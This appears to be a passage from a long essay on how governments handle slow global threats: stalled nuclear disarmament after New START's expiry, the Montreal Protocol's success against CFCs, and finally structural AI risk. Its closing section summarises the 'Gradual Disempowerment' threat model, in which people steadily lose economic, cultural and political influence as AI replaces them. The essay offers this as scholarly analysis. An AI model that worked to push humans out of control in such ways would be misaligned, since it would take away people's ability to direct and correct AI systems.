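The total number of warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the number of usable warheads rose by about 130 in 2025. About 90 of those come from a higher estimate for Russia, which partly reflects better information about weapons it already had. China added about 20. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) counts the 2025 rise as the ninth yearly increase in a row.

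As with the emissions gap, the total number of warheads gives a misleading impression of progress. Russia and the United States have fewer than 2,400 retired warheads left to dismantle, and they are dismantling them more slowly than before. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

### Fewer warheads, no warheads, no new owners

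Cutting arsenals, abolishing them and stopping their spread are separate goals, and governments have had very different success with each.

Even after very deep cuts, a nuclear war could be catastrophic. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between India and Pakistan, which have 3 per cent of the world's warheads, could starve more than two billion people in the worst case they modelled, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight. Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) simulated a smaller war between the two countries and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the famine might be much milder, though the direct deaths would still be enormous.

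Governments have had the most success in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is probably part of the reason. It let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons for the time being, while every other member promised not to acquire any. In return, those members got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment from all parties, in Article VI, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

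Article VI sets no deadline. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that countries must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them, and in 2000 the five nuclear powers in the treaty gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Four countries have given up nuclear weapons on their territory. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, soon after withdrawing its troops from the war in Angola and as white rule was ending. Inspectors later checked its production records. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus inherited Soviet warheads and had sent them all to Russia by 1996. Several other countries, including Sweden, South Korea and Brazil, stopped working towards a bomb before they had one.

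These cases show that states sometimes give up nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence that the present nuclear powers would. South Africa no longer faced the threat it had armed against, and Ukraine had never had the codes to launch its missiles. Later events have also made disarmament less attractive. In 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Libya abandoned its nuclear programme in 2003, and in 2011 rebels overthrew its ruler with the help of NATO air strikes. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, observes that influential people, including some world leaders, now recommend nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

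### The standstill

The last treaty that limited US and Russian arsenals, New START, ended on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep observing the main limits informally, but Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the treaty expired without a US reply. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

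The two countries also lost the legal right to inspect each other's forces, though inspections had stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 both governments stopped exchanging the data they used to publish. Without such data, each side has to guess at the other's forces, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that military planners will assume the worst.

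The US government wants a new agreement that includes China. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is so much smaller. That objection is reasonable, since China has 620 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. But China's stockpile is growing, which makes the United States less willing to accept limits that bind only itself and Russia. By December 2026, no negotiations had begun with either Russia or China, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

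The leaders of all three countries did meet, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, pointed out that Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in the same week of 1985. The same three countries, with Britain and France, had repeated it in January 2022 and also named a world without nuclear weapons as their ultimate goal, which the Shenzhen declaration omitted.

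NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. In May 2026, they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused and objected that the draft no longer condemned the US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. In 2022, Russia had objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear power plant it was occupying. In 2015, the United States had blocked a proposal for a conference on banning weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

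He may be too gloomy. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and the treaty stays in force without a final document. Even when members did agree, they achieved little. In 2010, they adopted a plan of 64 actions, but the nuclear powers have carried out few of those on disarmament.

Countries that lost patience with this process negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 of them adopted in 2017. Its members may not develop, possess or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They also agreed on a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete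 News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In their declaration, they called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" (quoted in Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026).

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. The ban clearly fits Barrett's suspicion about treaties, since its members had no nuclear weapons to give up. Its supporters hope it will stigmatize nuclear weapons, as earlier treaties did with landmines and poison gas, but so far there is little sign that the nuclear powers feel this stigma.

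### Three ways to rank the outcomes

Suppose two nuclear states must each decide whether to disarm. Their choices depend on how they rank the four possible outcomes. The table shows three possible rankings, with each outcome scored from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Preference for deterrence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both disarm | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Only the other state disarms | 4 | 3 | 4 |
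| Neither disarms | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Only this state disarms | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under any of these rankings, a state keeps its weapons if it expects the other to do the same, so the fact that both have arsenals doesn't show which game they are playing. The rankings differ in what could persuade a state to disarm.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state would like to agree to disarm and then cheat. Suppose the scores are amounts, and that if inspectors catch a state cheating, the other state rearms and both end up with 2. A state that cheats in secret gets 4 and one that complies gets 3, so the treaty works only if inspectors would catch more than half of all cheating.

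A state in the assurance game doesn't want to cheat, but it worries that the other might. With these scores, it disarms if it thinks the chance of the other cheating is below 50 per cent. But a score of 1 is too high for being defenceless against a nuclear-armed enemy. If that outcome scores −100, the state disarms only if it thinks the chance is below about 1 per cent. Two governments that sincerely want abolition could keep their weapons for ever because neither can be that sure of the other.

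If both states prefer mutual deterrence to abolition, inspections will not lead them to give up all their nuclear weapons. They might still scrap weapons they consider surplus, or install a hotline, to make deterrence cheaper or safer.

Verification also gets harder as numbers fall, because small violations matter more. Hiding 20 extra warheads gives a state an advantage of about 1 per cent if each side may deploy 1,550, but a monopoly if the limit is zero. New START mostly relied on counting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough for satellites to see, whereas a warhead fits in a van. A state that disarmed could also rebuild. The United States, for example, stores roughly 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads. The strategist Fred Iklé pointed out in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", that detecting a violation is not enough, because the other parties must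 also be willing to respond.

No single ranking fits the whole record. The unverified cuts of 1991 suggest that neither side saw much advantage in keeping those particular weapons, so there was little to gain by cheating. The cuts stopped at thousands of warheads even when relations were at their best, which fits a preference for deterrence. Officially, the nuclear powers rank abolition first. In Prague in 2009, Barack Obama committed to seek a world without nuclear weapons (Doyle, 2013, *Why Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*). Yet his government also began a programme to replace nearly all US nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers, and Kristensen and colleagues conclude that all nine nuclear states plan to stay armed indefinitely.

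A country's ranking can also change with its leader. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev seriously discussed abolishing all their nuclear weapons, but failed to agree because Reagan would not confine research on missile defence to the laboratory. Margaret Thatcher, his closest ally, was appalled that he had considered it.

### Schelling's nervous world

The case for deterrence rests on more than national pride. Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on conflict and cooperation, made that case after four American elder statesmen, including Henry Kissinger, revived the idea of abolishing nuclear weapons. His main worry in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009) was what would happen after disarmament. Countries would still know how to build a bomb. In a serious crisis, each capable country would fear that its rival was rebuilding, so a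 dozen or so governments would keep plans to rearm at once and to strike the others' facilities. The first to have a few bombs could use them to coerce everyone else. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," Schelling wrote, in a passage that First Things (2009) reprinted, and "it would be a nervous world". Under deterrence, striking first gains a country little, because the victim's submarines can still retaliate.

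The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *The Extortionist's Doctrine* answers with the arguments of George Lee Butler, a general who commanded US strategic nuclear forces in the early 1990s and later campaigned against them. Butler objected that deterrence makes a country's survival depend on infallible human judgement. Kissinger and the other three statesmen did not reject deterrence in principle, but they called reliance on it "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective" (quoted in Evangelista 2009, *Nuclear Abolition or Nuclear Umbrella?*).

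Abolitionists also have an answer to the race to rearm. Jonathan Schell argued in *The Abolition* (1984) that the ability to rebuild would itself deter, because an aggressor would know its victim could soon have bombs too. Rebuilding takes weeks or months, whereas a missile arrives in about half an hour, so a disarmed world would have more time to settle a crisis. A nuclear war in that world would also begin with only a handful of weapons. If abolition doubled the chance of nuclear use but made the average war less than half as deadly, expected deaths would still fall. Nobody knows how much abolition would change either the likelihood or the deadliness of nuclear war, so this part of the dispute remains open.

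Schelling's argument is much weaker as a defence of existing arsenals. China relied on a few hundred warheads for decades, and Kristensen and colleagues observe that none of the other seven nuclear states sees a need for more than that today. Russia and the United States together have 8,100 usable warheads, including most of the roughly 2,100 that are ready for launch at short notice. Each wants so many partly because it aims at the other's weapons, so every addition on one side creates new targets for the other. Above the few hundred deterrence seems to need, the two countries are in an ordinary arms race, and both would be better off if both had fewer.

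Domestic interests keep the arms race going, as they do with fossil fuel use. The new US land-based missile, Sentinel, will cost about 81 per cent more than originally estimated. Kristensen and Korda note that before officials approved it, they dismissed alternatives that appeared workable and might have been much cheaper. Senators from the states with missile bases have long worked together to defend those bases.

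### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), Schelling recalled that in 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow had declared nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their weapons. The powers nearly doubled their arsenals instead, and there was no nuclear war. This supports Schubert's claim that forecasters underestimate how well people avoid disaster. Schelling was unsure whether to call the outcome an achievement or "stunning good fortune".

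The nuclear powers have had some success in limiting the danger. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons against opponents that had none. Fear of retaliation may have played some part, since those opponents had nuclear-armed backers, but a shared belief that nuclear weapons are different from other weapons probably did too. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 prompted Washington and Moscow to set up a hotline and agree to stop testing bombs in the atmosphere.

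There is also evidence that luck helped prevent nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, US ships dropped practice depth charges around a Soviet submarine whose captain, by one officer's later account, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. In November 1979, US warning computers displayed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live system. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly guessed that it was a false alarm. Patricia Lewis and colleagues (2014), in a study for Chatham House, counted 13 occasions since 1962 on which someone came close to using nuclear weapons.

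These stories are easily overstated. If Petrov had decided differently, the alarm would have gone to his superiors, who might also have doubted it, and in 1979 other sensors soon showed that nothing was coming. A system that catches its errors is working to some extent. But Arkhipov was on that submarine by chance, so his presence is not evidence of how well humanity can coordinate.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't show how large the risk has been. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5 per cent every year, humanity would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding one for 81 years. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent, 92 per cent. So the record makes a very high risk unlikely but hardly distinguishes between the two lower figures, even before allowing for the fact that few people might be around to study it after a nuclear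 war. The difference matters greatly for the future, since a risk of 1 per cent a year means a 63 per cent chance of nuclear war over a century.

### A choice or a failure

Governments and most of the public have known since August 1945 what nuclear weapons do, and the nuclear powers have repeatedly acknowledged the danger in writing, so ignorance does not explain the standstill in disarmament.

Whether the nuclear-armed states had a practical remedy depends on the goal. Smaller arsenals would save money, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that the nine states spent about $100 billion on their weapons in 2024. Keeping to New START's limits for another year would have required almost no sacrifice. Abolition is harder because nobody has shown how to verify it or how to stop a race to rearm. If Schelling is right, its drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, and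 keeping some nuclear weapons is a considered choice. The survival of nuclear weapons is therefore disputed evidence of collective failure, unlike the missed climate targets. The thousands of surplus warheads and the loss of the last limits are better evidence, because even a firm believer in deterrence has little reason to want either.

Judged only by the number of weapons, the response is far better than it was in 1986, but it has been getting worse for nine years. The nuclear powers have done badly compared with South Africa, though South Africa had less to fear. They have also fallen short of their own promises. Article VI arguably obliges them only to negotiate, and it sets no deadline, but in December 2026 the countries with the three largest arsenals were not negotiating about those arsenals.

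## The ozone layer: a slow threat that was met

Governments did more than they promised to protect the ozone layer, whereas they have done less than they promised on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and nuclear weapons. In 1987 they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and by 2010 they had stopped nearly all production of them for uses that release them into the air. This is the best case for the mobilization claim, because the danger was slow, global and invisible.

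### From a theory to a treaty

The ozone layer, 15 to 30 kilometres up, absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and damages crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) don't burn, aren't very toxic and react with almost nothing, so by the early 1970s manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that the stability of CFCs made them a threat to the ozone layer. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom. It can then react with another ozone molecule, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of them.

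Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Even so, many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays, and the US government banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans. But other uses of CFCs kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was close to its earlier peak.

The industry resisted regulation. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible evidence showed they were harmful, but insisted there was none yet. In 1980, producers and users of CFCs formed a group to lobby against further regulation. Around that time, DuPont also wound down its research on substitutes, since nobody would buy a more expensive chemical unless forced to.

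In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this. *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara, 2020) states that the threat "proved far worse than forecast".

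The ozone hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused it. The research flights that largely settled the question were still under way when diplomats adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Governments therefore acted on incomplete evidence, as they would have had to do on climate change in 1990. The American position was in doubt until the summer of 1987. Some of Ronald Reagan's officials opposed strict controls, and his interior secretary reportedly suggested that people wear hats and sunglasses instead.

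DuPont changed its position last. In early March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, a NASA-led scientific panel reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

The first version of the treaty was too weak to repair the ozone layer, but its members kept strengthening it.

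| Year and place | Main decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1987, Montreal | Halve the use of five CFCs by 1999 |
| 1990, London | End CFC use by 2000; create a fund for poorer countries |
| 1992, Copenhagen | Bring the end of CFCs forward to 1996; start phasing out HCFCs, their first replacements |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut the use of HFCs, the next replacements, by 80 per cent or more |

Poorer countries got more time at each step, and had to give up CFCs by 2010.

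### The ozone layer today

In the late 1980s, the world made about a million tonnes of CFCs a year. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the Montreal Protocol, says countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty covers.

The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP assess it every four years. In their 2022 assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, they expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next assessment's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

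The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, and its peak ozone deficit was over a quarter smaller than the 1990–2010 average, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US agency that tracks the hole with NASA, attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and still expected recovery later this century.

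Without the treaty, the damage would have been enormous. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell told Axios, in *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have almost entirely destroyed the layer by the middle of this century. A simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) showed a smaller loss, with two thirds of the world's ozone gone by 2065 if CFC production grew by 3 per cent a year. Production might not have grown that fast for that long, but even a fraction of this loss would have caused many cancers.

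### A cut worth making alone

In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that carrying out the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth $3,575 billion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States alone made the same cuts, its benefits would still be $1,373 billion, or about $65 for each dollar spent. A state that cuts alone in the 50-state example gets back less than 10 cents on the dollar. The agency looked more than a century ahead and valued each life at millions of dollars, but even if it had overstated the benefits fiftyfold, they would have exceeded the costs.

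Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008) attributes much of the treaty's success to this kind of calculation. By this estimate, the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma. American companies still had a reason to want a treaty, since a national law alone would have left their foreign competitors free to keep selling CFCs. Their lobby group endorsed international limits in 1986.

This makes the ozone case less impressive as an example of collective control. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied early cuts in CFC emissions and concluded that the treaty largely formalized what countries were willing to do anyway, as Barrett suspects of treaties in general. But their argument covers only the first few years and does not explain why India and China, which expected less benefit and wanted cheap refrigerators, also gave up CFCs.

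The economics of CFCs also helped. A few companies, mostly in the United States, Western Europe and Japan, made most of the world's supply, so governments had few firms to regulate. Many users found substitutes quickly once they had to look. Spray cans could use cheaper gases, and electronics makers learned to clean circuit boards with water or not to clean them at all. DuPont, which had been the largest opponent of a ban, earned only about 2 per cent of its revenue from CFCs, and a ban would create a market for the more expensive replacements it could make. The company went on to supply substitutes, though historians still argue about how far science or profit changed its mind.

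### Payments and trade bans

India and China stayed out of the treaty at first. They joined after the London meeting of 1990 created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals.

The 50-state example shows why such payments can work. An outsider loses 9.5 units by cutting its emissions, but the cut is worth 1 unit to each of the other 49 states. If each of them pays the outsider 0.2, it receives 9.8 and comes out 0.3 ahead, while each payer still gains 0.8. The payers can free ride on one another, but this is a smaller problem when the sums are small. The fund has collected roughly $5 billion since 1991. In November 2026, after negotiating into the early hours, governments agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

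The treaty also penalizes countries that stay out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. The original text extended the ban to products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. South Korea exported such products and joined in 1992, by most accounts largely to protect its export markets.

In the 50-state example, an outsider joins if it would lose more from being excluded from trade than the 9.5 units it would lose by cutting. Suppose trade between any two states is worth 1 unit to each, and members stop all trade with non-members. A state that stays out then loses 1 unit for every member, while a state that joins loses 1 unit for every state still outside.

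| Existing members | Trade lost by staying out | Trade lost by joining | Net gain from joining, after the 9.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 39 | −38.5 |
| 25 | 25 | 24 | −8.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 49 | 49 | 0 | 39.5 |

The trade ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With fewer than 30 members, no outsider wants to join. Once there are 30, outsiders benefit from joining, and the benefit grows with each new member until all 50 have joined.

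The number of members also determines whether the threat to cut off trade is credible. If 11 states formed a treaty, each would have to give up 39 units of trade to punish the outsiders, while the treaty earns it only half a unit, so no outsider would expect them to do it. If 49 states have joined, each gives up 1 unit by shutting out the last state, which loses 49. The last state will probably join, and the members then regain their trade with it and gain another unit each when it makes its own cuts.

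So a trade ban needs a large group to start with. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. (Barrett's model also has the number 11, but this is a coincidence.) The largest consumers were members from the beginning, and no country had to start a trade war with only a handful of allies. The real ban was also much narrower than the one in the example, so it cost members little. It also protected their manufacturers, because production could not simply move to countries outside the treaty.

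A threat like this may work without anyone carrying it out. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002, which the World Trade Organization judged illegal. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

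Every country has now ratified the Protocol. It is hard to say how much of that was due to the trade ban and how much to the fund, since both were in place by 1990. India and China had large home markets and held out until the fund existed, which suggests the trade ban alone would not have brought them in.

### The CFC-11 emissions from eastern China

Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018) discovered that somebody was making CFC-11 again. This gas, used mostly to make insulating foam, breaks down slowly, so its concentration falls by only about 2 per cent a year even without new emissions. Old foam and refrigerators still leak some, so scientists expected a somewhat slower fall. But after 2012 the decline slowed by about half, and the researchers calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries reported almost no production.

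The measurements pointed to eastern Asia. That summer, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Matt Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, global emissions had fallen by about a quarter, to roughly their level before the increase.

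Monitoring worked in this case, though about six years passed between the first extra emissions and their discovery. Independent measurements revealed the cheating, which did not appear in the countries' own reports. Scientists could locate the source of much of the increase only because two stations happened to be downwind of it. They never located the source of the rest, since many regions have no such stations.

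Governments have not fixed this weakness. At their meeting in November 2026, they could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions or on stronger measures against illegal trade. Two months earlier, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) had reported WMO's warning that the ability to track the recovery was disappearing.

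Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), Reimann, Western and colleagues found in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that about 3.6 per cent escapes and that this use of the chemicals grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. If the leaks continue, they could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. The study starts from a later recovery date than WMO's 2040, so only the length of the delay is comparable.

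### What climate change lacked

The response to ozone depletion shows that humanity can deal with a slow, global and invisible danger. Governments acted on scientists' warning before most of the harm had occurred, and they changed the outcome. Climate change became front-page news a year after the Montreal Protocol, and many of the same governments hoped to repeat their success.

CFCs were used in a limited range of products, while fossil fuels supply about four fifths of the world's energy. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objected to Sunstein's comparison partly for this reason. Far more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, so the remedy has to be broader. Producers' interests also differed. DuPont could expect to sell the replacement for CFCs, whereas a coal company has little to sell once its customers switch to solar power.

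Acting alone also looked like a bad bargain for the United States. Sunstein cites an estimate by Nordhaus and a colleague that the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Newer estimates of climate damage would make the benefits much larger, but American politicians in the 1990s did not have them. The calculation they did have weighed against action, unlike the one for CFCs.

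Trade bans are also harder to use. Customs officers can check whether a refrigerator contains CFCs, but almost every product takes energy to make. Barrett notes that two identical goods from the same country can have very different carbon footprints, depending on how each factory got its electricity. He also doubts that a ban severe enough to deter free riders would seem credible or legitimate. Eichner and Pethig (2015) modelled an embargo against countries that stay out of a climate treaty. In some cases the threat would have held a global treaty together if countries had believed it, but it was not credible because carrying it out would hurt members too much. Payments among members sometimes made the threat credible. In other cases the embargo was useless or made things worse.

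The European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and a few other goods since January 2026. The charge protects European factories from competitors that pollute freely, but it is much milder than exclusion from trade. Barrett had warned that such charges do not solve the free-rider problem.

Payments would also have to be much larger. The ozone fund will have about $230 million a year to spend until 2029. At the 2024 climate conference, rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for poorer ones by 2035. That is over a thousand times as much, and many recipients called it inadequate.

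For HFCs, however, the conditions were nearly the same as for CFCs. These greenhouse gases replaced the earlier refrigerants and do not harm ozone, but they trap a great deal of heat. Barrett had recommended in 2008 that countries negotiate separate climate agreements for individual gases and sectors. In 2016, countries added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, which already had a fund, a reporting system and rules on trade with non-members. The Kigali Amendment has 164 parties, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

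## Structural AI risk and the attempts to coordinate on it

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) cites the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that rival countries can contain the side effects of a new technology. The second treaty limited missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, who study international politics, thought that AI analysts were neglecting the dangers that call for such agreements.

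Most analysts at the time divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video or building a drone that finds its own target. In an accident, a system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Structural AI risk requires neither, because it comes from the way AI changes incentives and competition.

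Railways may have created a risk of this kind in 1914. European armies depended on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war, though others disagree. AI might similarly destabilise nuclear deterrence by helping one country track another's missiles and submarines. A government that feared losing its weapons would then have a reason to strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

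One way to recognise a structural risk is to ask whether it would have stayed about the same if a single person or company had behaved better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

The three kinds of risk overlap. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. A more cautious engineer might have left the brake on and saved her life, but would have faced the same competitive pressure.

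### How people could lose influence step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes what may be the most extreme structural risk. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and states as AI gradually replaces them in each. This would not require an AI system to seize power or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people now mostly because they depend on them. Companies produce what people want because people have wages to spend. About 60 per cent of US national income goes to workers, and household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Ideas need people to spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them.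 People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or going on strike, but Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence matters more, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

As evidence, the paper points to states that live on oil revenue, which need taxpayers less and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Political scientists dispute how strong this effect is. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth made countries less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can apparently survive a large income that doesn't come from taxpayers. But Norway still needs its citizens for nearly everything else.

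The second step is competition. A company that insists on human decisions will be slower and more expensive than one that leaves them to AI. Training an expert takes years, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers also pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for human workers, and few such rules apply to AI. Workers who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so companies find fewer people to hire. Governments face the same pressure from rival states. People can lose influence even if no company or government wants them to, because those that hold back from using AI fall behind and others take their place.

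Earlier machines also replaced workers, yet labour's share of US income stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this was because those machines took over only particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. AI may eventually do almost all mental work better and more cheaply than people, which would leave them few other jobs to move to.

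Growing wealth could hide workers' loss of influence over the economy. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 of them in wages. If AI multiplies output by five while the workers' share falls to 20 per cent, wages rise to 100. Workers are two thirds richer, but the share of the economy that their spending directs is only a third of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the workers' share falls to 5 per cent instead, wages drop to 25, and people may have to bid against AI businesses for land and energy. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people struggle to meet even their basic needs.

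People could also live on shares in AI companies or on payments from the state, so falling wages need not make them poor. But the third step of the argument is that repairing one institution can weaken people's influence over another, and each loss of influence makes the others harder to reverse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it prevents poverty, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes. If the state also has automated police, it has even less to fear from its citizens. AI companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

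### Whether people would notice and stop it

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would not necessarily notice a gradual loss of human influence and coordinate to stop it. Elections would continue, public services might improve and the economy would grow. There is also no established way to measure how much influence people have over an economy or a culture, so a slow decline would be hard to detect.

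Even if people notice that they are losing influence to AI, that might not be enough to prevent it. Any limit on AI means giving up some of its benefits, and the larger those benefits are, the more people gain by evading the limit. A country that limits AI alone may preserve its citizens' influence at home but lose power to countries that don't. Citizens could end up with the least influence in the countries with the strongest economies. By then, AI might also give governments and companies so much influence over public opinion that citizens would find it harder to organise.

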